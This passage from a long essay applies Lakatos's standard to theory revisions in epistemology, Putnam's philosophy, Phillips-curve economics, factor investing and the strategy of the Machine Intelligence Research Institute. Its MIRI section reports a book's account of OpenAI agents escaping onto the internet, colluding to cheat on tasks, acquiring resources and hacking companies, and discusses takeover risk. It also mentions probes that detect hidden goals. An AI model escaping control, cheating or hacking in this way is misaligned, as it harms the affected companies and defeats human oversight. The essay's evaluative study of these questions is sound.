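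Robert Nozick (1981) turned that idea into a condition now called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. Henry's belief that he sees a barn fails this condition, because he would still have believed it if he had been looking at a façade. Saul Kripke replied by changing the story slightly, so that the real barn is red and nobody can build a red façade. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is then sensitive, because he would not hold it if there were no red barn there, but his belief that he sees a barn is still not sensitive. On Nozick's account, he would know that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn.

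Ernest Sosa (1999) reversed the condition. He called a belief safe if the person would hold it only if it were true, which means roughly that it could not easily have been false. Suppose someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. She would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so her belief is not sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so her belief is safe, and most people would say that she knows. One difficulty for safety is that a lucky guess at a theorem counts as safe, because the theorem could not have been false, even though the guess is not knowledge.

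Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why so many repairs had failed in the same way. She gave a method for building counterexamples to any added condition that makes a belief likely to be true without guaranteeing it. The method starts with someone who meets the condition but, by bad luck, has a false belief, then adds a piece of good luck that makes the belief true after all. In one of her examples, Mary sees a man in her living room and believes that her husband is there. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband is also in the room, where she can't see him. Strengthening the condition doesn't block this method unless the condition then guarantees truth. Sensitivity and safety do guarantee truth, but they have faced other kinds of counterexamples.

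Timothy Williamson concluded in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that the pursuit of analyses of knowledge was a degenerating research programme. He suggested that knowledge may have necessary conditions without being a combination of them. For example, everything red is coloured, but nobody expects to define red as "coloured, plus something else" without mentioning red again. On his view, philosophers should use knowledge to explain belief and evidence, not the other way round.

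By Lakatos's standard this was a fair verdict on the search. Its central commitment, that knowledge is true belief plus something philosophers can state independently, stayed fixed for decades while they changed the extra condition to deal with the latest counterexample. But the repairs produced ideas that outlasted the project. Williamson himself uses a form of safety as a necessary condition on knowledge. Sensitivity is also useful in the theory of legal evidence. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people in a stadium got in without paying, and a court is asked to find against one of them on that figure alone. Most people think this would be unjust, although the probability that he didn't pay is 99%. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher pointed out in 2012 that the evidence would be the same if he had bought a ticket, so it is not sensitive to whether he did. Nozick hadn't designed his condition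 for courts, so its use in legal theory is about as close as philosophy gets to a successful new prediction.

The data are judgements about imaginary cases, and they are open to some doubt. Edouard Machery and colleagues (2017) found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tend to agree with philosophers about cases like Gettier's. But David Colaço and colleagues (2014) found that ordinary people tend to say the driver in fake-barn cases does know he is seeing a barn. Goldman may therefore have given up his causal theory because of a case that most people outside philosophy judge differently.

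In 1983, a reader of Robert Shope's book-length survey of the proposals and counterexamples could have noticed that the conditions kept getting longer while the failures stayed much the same. That reader didn't have Zagzebski's argument, but it uses no fact that was unavailable in 1963. After the third or fourth failure, it would have been worth asking whether the failures had a common cause before trying a fifth repair.

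### Putnam's changes of view

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) changed his mind so often that colleagues joked about it. Daniel Dennett's satirical *Philosophical Lexicon* defines a "hilary" as a brief but significant period in a distinguished philosopher's career, as in "what I thought three or four hilaries ago".

In the 1960s Putnam founded functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what other states and behaviour it produces. He argued that an octopus and a human can both be in pain although their brains have little in common, so pain can't be a particular kind of brain state. He compared mental states to the states of a computer program, which can run on many kinds of machine.

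By 1988, in *Representation and Reality*, Putnam had rejected the theory, partly by turning his original argument against it. Two people can both believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood while reasoning about cats quite differently, so the same belief can play different roles in thinking, just as it can occur in different materials. He also used his 1975 thought experiment about Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same inner organisation, but they mean different things by "water". What people think therefore depends partly on their surroundings.

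He changed his mind at least twice about realism, the view that the world is as it is whatever anyone believes. In 1975 he wrote that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. In December 1976 he attacked what he called metaphysical realism, and he soon came to hold that truth is what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. He argued, among other things, that if the world contains enough objects, any consistent theory can be matched to them in a way that makes it true. Unless something independent of our theories makes one matching correct, a theory that passed every possible test could not be false.

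In the 1990s he gave up that account of truth as well. He pointed out that it might be true that there are no intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, even if nobody could ever establish it. He now defended a more commonsense realism, in which people perceive the world directly rather than through inner representations.

Putnam set out his ideal-conditions account in *Reason, Truth and History* in 1981. For a reader who knew that he had defended a very different view six years earlier, his belief in the new one was weak evidence for it. She still had good reason to read him carefully, because he had helped to invent one of the leading theories of mind and gave arguments for his changes that other people could check. His record was better evidence that his arguments deserved her time than that his conclusion was right.

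Some of Putnam's arguments outlasted the positions he drew from them. Philosophers still use his octopus example to argue against identifying pain with a brain state, and Twin Earth remains a standard argument that meaning depends on the environment. He kept both ideas when he left functionalism, and much of his case against it rested on them. Each revision clarified what the previous theory had left out, though his successive accounts of truth never settled the dispute about realism.

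A reversal can also be a mistake. Putnam, the founder of functionalism, argued in 1988 that the view has no content, because every ordinary physical object goes through enough states to count as running any simple program without inputs and outputs. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation must also be something that would have behaved correctly in other circumstances, and a rock would not have. Many philosophers remained functionalists after Putnam's reversal. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by Chalmers and David Bourget, about a third of respondents accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than chose any rival.

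## What happened when economists kept revising their models?

Economists have far more data than philosophers, so it should be easier to tell which of their revisions were improvements. In the 1970s some of them tried to judge this by Lakatos's standard. Spiro Latsis, one of Lakatos's students, organised a conference in Nafplion, Greece, in 1974 and published its papers on economics two years later. Lakatos's ideas dominated the study of how economists reason for about fifteen years. Latsis sponsored a second conference, on Capri in 1989, which led to *Appraising Economic Theories*, edited by Neil de Marchi and Mark Blaug. Mäki, in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, recalls the mood on Capri as a "happy funeral" for Lakatos's approach.

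Latsis himself had applied the standard to the theory of the firm in 1972. In the usual models a firm's situation leaves it only one sensible choice, so economists can ignore how its managers think. Economists had moved from a model in which firms sell identical goods to monopolistic competition, in which their goods differ. Latsis judged the programme degenerating because the second model made no novel predictions, and he favoured a rival programme that studied how people in firms actually decide. Mäki thinks he was right about the rival, since behavioural economics has flourished. But monopolistic competition also made a comeback, and economists later used it to explain international trade and the growth of cities.

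### Disputes over cores and novel facts

Most economists accepted that their schools had hard cores but couldn't agree on what was in them. *A Review of Kuhnian and Lakatosian "Explanations" in Economics* (Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, 2005) lists many attempts to identify their contents. A. W. Coats found eight core propositions in the theory that explains prices by marginal utility, the satisfaction people get from one more unit of a good. Blaug identified only one in human capital theory, that people spend on themselves partly for future benefits.

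General equilibrium theory studies how prices in all markets fit together. E. Roy Weintraub's core for the theory included the claims that people have preferences and choose the best option open to them. Daniel Hausman objected that economists from rival schools, including Marxists, also accept some of Weintraub's propositions. He also pointed out that some general equilibrium models omit standard assumptions about preferences, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

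Mäki thinks critics can make too much of this. Some elements of any science are more stable than others, and it is reasonable to treat the stable ones as fixed for a short period, although this simplification will fail over a long enough period. An outsider could likewise list what Plumbline's researchers treated as fixed in a given year without claiming that the list defines the agenda permanently.

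Hands (1993), in *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology*, found that economists who used Lakatos's terms as he did seldom identified novel facts. Much of what economists regard as progress is explaining a familiar fact, or explaining it with fewer assumptions. Their predictions also tend to give only the direction of a change, which is easy to get right.

The main dispute was over whether John Maynard Keynes's programme had predicted novel facts. Blaug had called the programme progressive and named chronic unemployment as its principal novel prediction. Hands replied in 1985 that unemployment was already well known in 1936, and that Keynes had used many of the facts he "predicted" to build his theory. Blaug then pointed to the multiplier, the claim that an extra pound of government spending raises national income by more than a pound. Salanti (2012), in *Two short essays on Mark Blaug's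 last intellectual battles*, sides with Blaug, at least for the 1930s and 1940s. McGovern (1995), in *On a maze of second thoughts*, treats the search for novel facts in Keynesian economics as a failure.

Blaug defended Lakatos by separating the claim that people ought to judge a programme by its new predictions from the claim that scientists actually do. He kept the first but conceded that the second was largely false of economists. This position is consistent, but as Salanti points out, it doesn't explain why economists held general equilibrium theory in high esteem for decades when, in Blaug's view, it had made no empirical progress. Researchers' enthusiasm for a revised theory can therefore be poor evidence that it predicts anything.

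Lakatos's test compares rival programmes, but Mäki notes that most economists who applied it examined one programme at a time. Even Latsis measured the progress of only one of his two programmes.

### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, has a clearer record, because economists wrote each version as an equation. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, began with the idea that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work. From British figures for 1861 to 1913 he obtained

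*y* + 0.900 = 9.638*x*^(−1.394),

where *y* is the yearly percentage rise in wages and *x* the percentage of workers unemployed. At 2% unemployment, wages rise by 2.8% a year. At 5% they hardly rise at all.

The fit was not very impressive. Phillips reduced 53 years of data to six averages and drew his curve through them with three adjustable numbers, one of which he chose by trial and error. The relation hardly appeared between 1879 and 1886, but he suspected a fault in the wage index and found the usual pattern when he tried another. Humphrey (1986) reports that the figures for 1948 to 1957 also lay close to the curve, which is better evidence for it because Phillips had not used them to fit it.

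Economists soon replaced wages with prices, and many of them read the curve as a menu from which governments could choose a combination of inflation and unemployment. In 1967 and 1968 Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued that this menu would not last. In their version,

*π* = *π*ᵉ − *a*(*u* − *u*\*),

where *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, *u* is unemployment, and *u*\* is the "natural" rate to which unemployment returns when expectations are correct. Econlib explains the mechanism. When prices rise unexpectedly, workers notice that their wages have gone up before they notice that the money buys less, so they supply more labour. Once they expect the inflation they ask for higher pay, and unemployment goes back to its natural rate.

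Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *u*\* is 5%, and people expect inflation to match last year's rate. If the government holds unemployment at 3%, inflation rises by one percentage point every year, from 2% to 3% to 4%. Phelps and Friedman therefore predicted that low unemployment would bring rising inflation, and that high inflation could later coexist with high unemployment. The original curve allowed that combination only when import prices were rising very fast.

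| Year | US unemployment (%) | US consumer price inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1983 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 2010 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

In 1970, unemployment rose and inflation did not fall, which the oil shock of 1973 can't explain. A defender of the old curve could still blame the 1975 figures on the shock, since Phillips had made an exception for such years from the start. Phelps and Friedman's version is the clearest progressive revision in the curve's history, because they published it before any of these figures existed.

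The idea behind Friedman's success was much older. Humphrey shows in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve* that John Stuart Mill argued in the 1820s that inflation stimulates business only while people mistake it for higher demand. The success also did not extend to the rest of Friedman's programme. According to Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, Rod Cross judged that monetarism, the school Friedman led, gained empirical content until 1973 and then degenerated until 1981. Economists kept expected inflation in their models, but many of them gave up the monetarists' claims about the money supply.

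### Lucas's critique and the New Keynesian version

In 1976 Robert Lucas gave a general reason to distrust relations estimated from past data. A relation can be real but hold only under the policy in place when the data were collected. If a central bank has kept inflation near 2% for years, people expect 2%, and the data will show a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment around that figure. If the bank then accepts 6% inflation to lower unemployment, people come to expect 6%, and the gain in employment disappears.

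Something similar could happen to Plumbline. If developers start training models to pass its probes, the link the researchers measured between activations and hidden goals may no longer hold. Hands notes that merely testing an economic theory can have this effect, because people may change their expectations when they learn of the test.

Lucas and his allies, the New Classical economists, assumed that people's forecasts are wrong only by chance. Humphrey writes their version as *U* = *g*(*p* − *p*ᵉ), meaning that unemployment departs from its natural rate only when inflation surprises people. On this view, a central bank could lower inflation with few job losses if it announced its plan and people believed it. But when the US Federal Reserve brought inflation down, unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Perhaps people hadn't believed the Fed's promises, but that explanation came after the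 event. The historian Aurélien Goutsmedt finds that Lucas's arguments had not "totally overthrown" even the older forecasting models.

*The History of Macroeconomics* describes how New Keynesian economists then adopted Lucas's language in order to rebut him. In their standard model, only some firms can change their prices in any quarter, so those that can must think ahead:

*π*ₜ = *β*Eₜ[*π*ₜ₊₁] + *κx*ₜ.

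Here Eₜ[*π*ₜ₊₁] is the inflation people now expect next quarter, *β* is a number slightly below 1, and *x*ₜ is how far output exceeds its sustainable level. Past inflation doesn't appear, which implies that inflation should drop at once when people expect lower inflation and output stays at its sustainable level. In practice it usually falls slowly. In 1999 Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler allowed some firms to follow a rule of thumb based on past inflation:

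*π*ₜ = *γ*₁Eₜ[*π*ₜ₊₁] + *γ*₂*π*ₜ₋₁ + *κx*ₜ.

The extra term made the equation fit the data better, but economists already knew that inflation was sluggish, so by Lakatos's standard the term only explained away a failure. It may still be correct, since some firms probably do set prices this way. In 2014 Sophocles Mavroeidis, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and James Stock showed that equally reasonable choices of data and method led to very different estimates of the numbers in the equation. They concluded that economists had reached the limit of what they could learn about it from national statistics.

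Some working economists have used Lakatos's vocabulary against this programme. Farmer (2014), in *Neo-Paleo-Keynesianism*, used it to argue for his own alternative. But he described successful programmes as those that attract more new adherents than their competitors, and Lakatos would have rejected this test of popularity.

### From missing deflation to the inflation of 2021

US unemployment averaged about 9% from 2009 to 2012. In the earlier example, where people expect last year's inflation, four such years would have turned 2% inflation into deflation of about 6%. Inflation excluding food and energy never fell below about 0.5%. Many economists responded by assuming that people now expected 2% whatever had happened recently, and that unemployment had only a small effect:

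*π* = 2 − *a*(*u* − *u*\*), with *a* close to zero.

Economists had fitted this version of the model to a result they hadn't expected, but it predicted well for the rest of the decade. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019 and inflation stayed low.

*Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (2019) offered another explanation. It proposed that the curve is flat only when inflation is low and unemployment high, because firms and workers resist pay cuts. If so, with unemployment so low, inflation should start to rise, whereas the flat curve implied that it would hardly move. The paper called this "one of the most important tests of macroeconomics in a generation".

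The pandemic prevented a clean test of the bent curve. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, but it had already passed 5% a year earlier, when unemployment was still 5.9%. In work circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages. They found that the tight labour market mattered little at first and more later. Inflation therefore rose as the bent curve predicted, but probably not for the reason its supporters had given.

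In 2023 Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson replaced unemployment with *θ*, the number of job vacancies per unemployed worker. Leaving out their terms for supply shocks, their version is roughly

*π* = *π*ᵉ + *κ* ln *θ*, with a much larger *κ* when *θ* is above 1.

They too had already seen the surge. A related public dispute from July 2022 is better evidence, because two groups of economists took opposing positions before the result was known. Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued that vacancies could not fall much without a large rise in unemployment. Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Federal Reserve replied that the vacancy rate could fall to 4.6% while unemployment rose by only about one percentage point. By the summer of 2024 the vacancy rate had fallen to around that level, unemployment was a little above 4%, and inflation was about 3%. Figura and Waller were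 right, which supports the idea that a very tight labour market can cool without many people losing their jobs.

Policymakers also revised their plans. In 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would respond to shortfalls in employment but not to high employment alone, which made sense if low unemployment seldom caused inflation. In August 2025 it dropped that wording, along with its strategy of letting inflation run above 2% to make up for earlier years below 2%.

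### Testing factors on later returns

Financial economists can test their revisions more often, because markets produce new returns every day. In the 1960s William Sharpe and others proposed the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the market:

E[*R*ᵢ] − *R*₀ = *β*ᵢ(E[*R*ₘ] − *R*₀).

*R*ᵢ is the return on the share, *R*ₘ the return on the whole market and *R*₀ the return on a safe asset. A share with a *β* of 1.5 tends to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market rises or falls by 1%. To compensate investors for this risk, its extra return over the safe asset should be one and a half times the market's.

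In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported that US shares with a high *β* had not earned more between 1963 and 1990, once they allowed for company size. Small companies had earned more, and so had "value" companies, whose shares are cheap compared with the assets in their accounts. The next year they added a factor for each pattern:

*R*ᵢ − *R*₀ = *α*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ(*R*ₘ − *R*₀) + *s*ᵢSMB + *h*ᵢHML + error.

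SMB is the return on small companies minus the return on big ones, and HML is the return on value companies minus the return on expensive ones. If the model is right, the average return it leaves unexplained, *α*ᵢ, is zero.

Other researchers had already found both patterns, so Fama and French were fitting their model to known facts. But in 2000 James Davis joined them in collecting company accounts from before 1963, and they found that value companies had done just as well from 1929 to 1963 as they did later. In 2021, however, Fama and French reported that large value companies beat the market by 0.36 percentage points a month in the first half of 1963 to 2019, and by only 0.05 in the second. Returns vary so much that even this drop could have been chance, so 28 years of new data had not settled whether the effect still existed.

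In 2015 Fama and French added two more factors, RMW for profitable companies and CMA for companies that invest cautiously:

*R*ᵢ − *R*₀ = *α*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ(*R*ₘ − *R*₀) + *s*ᵢSMB + *h*ᵢHML + *r*ᵢRMW + *c*ᵢCMA + error.

In their US sample, the other four factors made HML redundant. Researchers had known since 1993 about momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months, but the five-factor model still could not explain it.

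By then researchers had published hundreds of other factors. Four teams tried to find out how many were real: Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu (2016); David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016); Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang (2020); and Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen (2023).

| Team | Factors examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, Liu and Zhu | 296 published as significant | 80 to 158 probably false, depending on the correction for multiple tests |
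| McLean and Pontiff | 97 | Returns 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication |
| Hou, Xue and Zhang | 452 | 65% failed the usual test and 82% failed a stricter one |
| Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen | 153 | About 82% held up |

Harvey, Liu and Zhu worried that worthless factors could pass statistical tests by luck. Researchers usually accept a factor if its average return is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If they try 1,000 worthless factors, about 50 will pass. Harvey and his colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 3 standard errors for new factors, which only about three of the 1,000 would pass.

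The last two teams disagree largely because of what they counted. Hou, Xue and Zhang included variables that the original papers had never claimed would predict returns, and often counted the same variable several times with different holding periods. They also weighted companies by size, because the smallest ones make up about 60% of US stocks but only 3% of the market's value. That weighting makes sense for investors, who would struggle to trade the smallest stocks in large quantities. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen left out factors that had not been significant in the original studies, limited the weight of the very largest companies, and adjusted returns for each factor's exposure to the market.

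Harvey and his colleagues argued that the standard of proof should rise with the number of factors tried, because every extra attempt is another chance of a fluke. Jensen and his colleagues instead sorted the 153 factors into 13 themes and treated similar factors as support for one another, as they would similar experiments. They found that most of the factors also worked in data from 93 countries. A critic can therefore count hundreds of revisions in the same papers where a defender counts 13 themes.

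McLean and Pontiff's results can also be read in two ways. At most 26% of the original return was a statistical accident, since that is how far returns fell before publication. They attributed the further drop after publication to investors who read the papers and traded on them, which is another example of Lucas's point that a published relation can change the behaviour that produced it. A 2020 study of 39 stock markets by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller gave this reading some support. It found a reliable decline after publication only in the US, which is probably the easiest market in which to trade on such findings.

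Later returns can also be used to test whether factors backed by theory hold up better. Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, without using theory. About half of the predictive power remained in later data, much the same as for factors from peer-reviewed papers, and factors with an explanation based on risk did no better. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov showed in 2025 how easy such explanations have become to produce. They picked 96 signals from a search of more than 30,000 and had language models write three complete papers about each. The three papers gave different theoretical reasons for the same pattern, so a reader who found one persuasive would have very little evidence about whether the pattern will last.

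## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute change, and what did it keep?

Since about 2003 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has warned that an AI far smarter than people would be dangerous unless someone first learned how to align it. MIRI has kept that conclusion while changing almost everything else. Its staff have built online communities, proved theorems, run a mostly secret engineering project and campaigned for governments to halt the race to build such an AI.

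### From hurrying AI to halting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Dalrymple held much the same view until 2012. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after he began to study how to make smarter-than-human AI friendly, and the institute changed direction for the first time.

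| Date | New priority | Main reason | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Speed up smarter-than-human AI | Greater intelligence brings greater morality | Starting point |
| About 2003 | Work out how to align it | Greater intelligence does not bring greater morality | Mission and claims |
| About 2006 | Build communities concerned with extinction risks and clear thinking | Too few people were equipped to help | Methods |
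| 2013 | Study the mathematics of agents | Fundamental problems needed full attention | Methods |
| 2017 | Engineering-heavy research | Alignable AI might need different foundations from today's machine learning | Methods |
| 2020 | Search for a new plan | The 2017 research was going too slowly | Methods, and claims about what could work |
| 2023 | Persuade governments and the public | Technical work would not finish in time, and people had started to listen | Methods, and claims about what could work |
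| 2024 | Close the agent foundations team | Leaders had too little hope in its work | Methods |

One of these changes nearly reversed another. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on research. Ten years later it put outreach ahead of research.

MIRI's short summaries of its past omit some of the changes listed in the table. MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building such AI without catastrophe. That leaves out the three years it spent trying to speed up AI development and about six years of community-building. The summaries also give different dates for the latest change. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority", but MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) dates the change to 2024. Someone who read only the fundraising page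 would count one revision instead of the seven in the table.

### A problem from agent foundations

Agent foundations is the search for mathematics that describes how an agent reasons and decides when it is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theory puts the agent outside its environment, with fixed inputs and outputs. But a real AI is a program running on a physical computer, and other agents may be able to read its code.

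One problem concerns two programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each program can read the other's code, and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate. This looks circular, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let *A* and *B* be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate, and let □*X* mean that *X* is provable. Then

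*A* ↔ □*B* and *B* ↔ □*A*.

If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then *A* is provable and so is *B*, and by the two rules both programs cooperate. The programs can follow this reasoning themselves, so they can prove

□(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).

Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X*" can also prove *X*. The programs can therefore prove "*A* and *B*", and they cooperate. This version assumes they have unlimited time to look for proofs. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a paper in which Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem, and the cooperation result, to programs with limited resources.

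The theorem is true whatever future AI turns out to be like, so proving it couldn't test MIRI's claims about how dangerous that AI would be. The researchers made progress on agent foundations for years without testing MIRI's core commitments.

### The research that failed

In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a separate project, which it kept mostly private. The researchers hoped to find workable foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

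Some later readers took this as a verdict on agent foundations too, but that work continued on a smaller scale. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Plumbline's researchers ran into a similar gap in Bayes' theorem when somebody thought of a new danger.

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. If the execution was poor, another team might succeed with the same idea. If the theory was flawed, that would count against the judgement of the people who chose it. Only the difficulty of the subject would support MIRI's view that alignment is very hard. Since MIRI hadn't published most of the research, outsiders couldn't work out which explanation was right.

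They also couldn't treat the failure as strong evidence for the core. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that alignment is extremely hard, and thinks a project this ambitious has a 95% chance of failing if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the failure raises her credence only to 0.73. Soares wrote that losing hope in MIRI's own research had not made its leaders more hopeful about other people's. That is consistent, because one approach's failure is little evidence that its rivals will work.

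The admission was unusually plain. It came from the people who had chosen the project, at the end of a year in which MIRI spent $7.7 million, the most it later listed for any year from 2019 to 2023. But MIRI had not said publicly what result would make it stop, so outsiders could not check whether it had stopped at the right time.

### The turn to policy

MIRI's leaders gave two reasons for the change in 2023. They had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. They also had more hope of being heard after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that March, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, drew more reasonable responses than they had predicted. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than anything else.

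MIRI soon said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One staff member disagreed on the record with the new priorities, arguing that MIRI was best at research and that regulators and AI companies needed better technical evidence more than public argument.

The agent foundations team left in 2024. Critics on LessWrong found this puzzling, because the point of a halt is to gain time for something, and theoretical alignment research is an obvious candidate. They asked why MIRI would not at least act as the team's legal sponsor. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed. The leaders had considered sponsoring the team and chose not to, so the decision was more than a change of emphasis. Several former members then sought money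 through a new network, which at first raised relatively little.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. By late 2026 MIRI was running a news service about AI, had drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race, and had begun a cinema advertising campaign.

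The 2023 change did come with a testable prediction that policymakers and the public would take the danger more seriously, and they have. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that September after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over extinction risk, and calls from the heads of leading AI companies for a slowdown. MIRI can't take credit for all of this, and no government has agreed to the halt it wants, but its judgement that the audience was changing looks right.

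### A stable core?

On a favourable reading, MIRI has kept the same core since about 2003 and changed only its means. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out a recent version of that core in five claims: AI will not stop at human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, building it with the wrong goals would be lethal, and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this. Without the third claim, there would be no case for a halt, and the research of 2013 and 2017 would have been much less urgent. Both depend on alignment being difficult, so that claim belongs to the core.

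The institute still says that alignment is hard, but its claim has become much stronger. In its early years it hoped that a small team might build a safe superintelligence. Now its leaders think that nobody can do so in time. A donor who accepted the earlier position had reason to fund research, but one who accepts the current position has reason to fund a campaign.

MIRI also changed its stated mission. In 2017 it wanted to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world" (MIRI, 2017). By 2025 its goal was to help humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about such AI. Its leaders no longer expect that MIRI could make superintelligence safe, but they still hold the older hope. When they announced the new strategy, they wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

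MIRI's own words also allow a less favourable reading. When its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the turn to policy, he described MIRI as a group of people with a loose set of shared intuitions about the challenges ahead. He wrote that they should drop any old belief or strategy that proved wrong and move on. This is a good attitude to error, but it leaves outsiders without a list of the staff's commitments or of what would prove those commitments wrong.

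Even the stated risk varies between its leaders. Yudkowsky gave AI a 99.5% chance of killing the reporter who wrote *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 profile in The New York Times. Soares put the risk of extinction above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). The figures are compatible, but someone who puts the risk at 51% could reasonably support very different policies from someone who puts it at 99.5%.

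MIRI's central forecast, that a superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, is hard to check under either reading. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, since they open by noting that critics expect their company's work to destroy the world. "Unfalsifiable" is slightly too strong, because the forecast would be wrong if someone built such a system and people survived. But nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast, and the halt MIRI wants would prevent the test. The predictions its researchers made along the way therefore matter more.

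### Predictions along the way

Some of Yudkowsky's early predictions failed badly. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. In a discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, another critic pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving "seed AI", had mocked neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power. Large companies built today's leading models using neural networks and enormous amounts of computing power.

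Yudkowsky doubted both symbolic AI and neural networks, so critics who say he bet on symbolic AI go too far. In 2008 he wrote that symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

Yudkowsky did better on the speed of progress. In 2022 he and Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, recorded their probabilities that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky's was above 16% and Christiano's was below 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two, which is modest but clear because both gave their numbers in advance. It doesn't show whether anyone can align AI.

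The behaviour of recent models bears more directly on MIRI's core claims. MIRI's researchers had long argued that capable AI systems would tend to seek resources and deceive people whatever their final goals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet that summer, worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and hacked other companies. People who had dismissed the idea of such behaviour should change their minds. But many researchers who think alignment is achievable had expected it too, so these events are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

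In other cases the two sides disagree about what MIRI predicted. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4's good grasp of human values counted against MIRI's older writings on how hard it would be to specify those values. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Each side could find support in old essays, as often happens when the essays gave no probabilities or dates.

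One MIRI employee defends the lack of detailed predictions with a comparison to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because confidence in Stockfish comes from chess programs having repeatedly beaten the best human players, and there is no such record for superintelligence. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one question the book leaves open is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

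### Praise, and complaints in two directions

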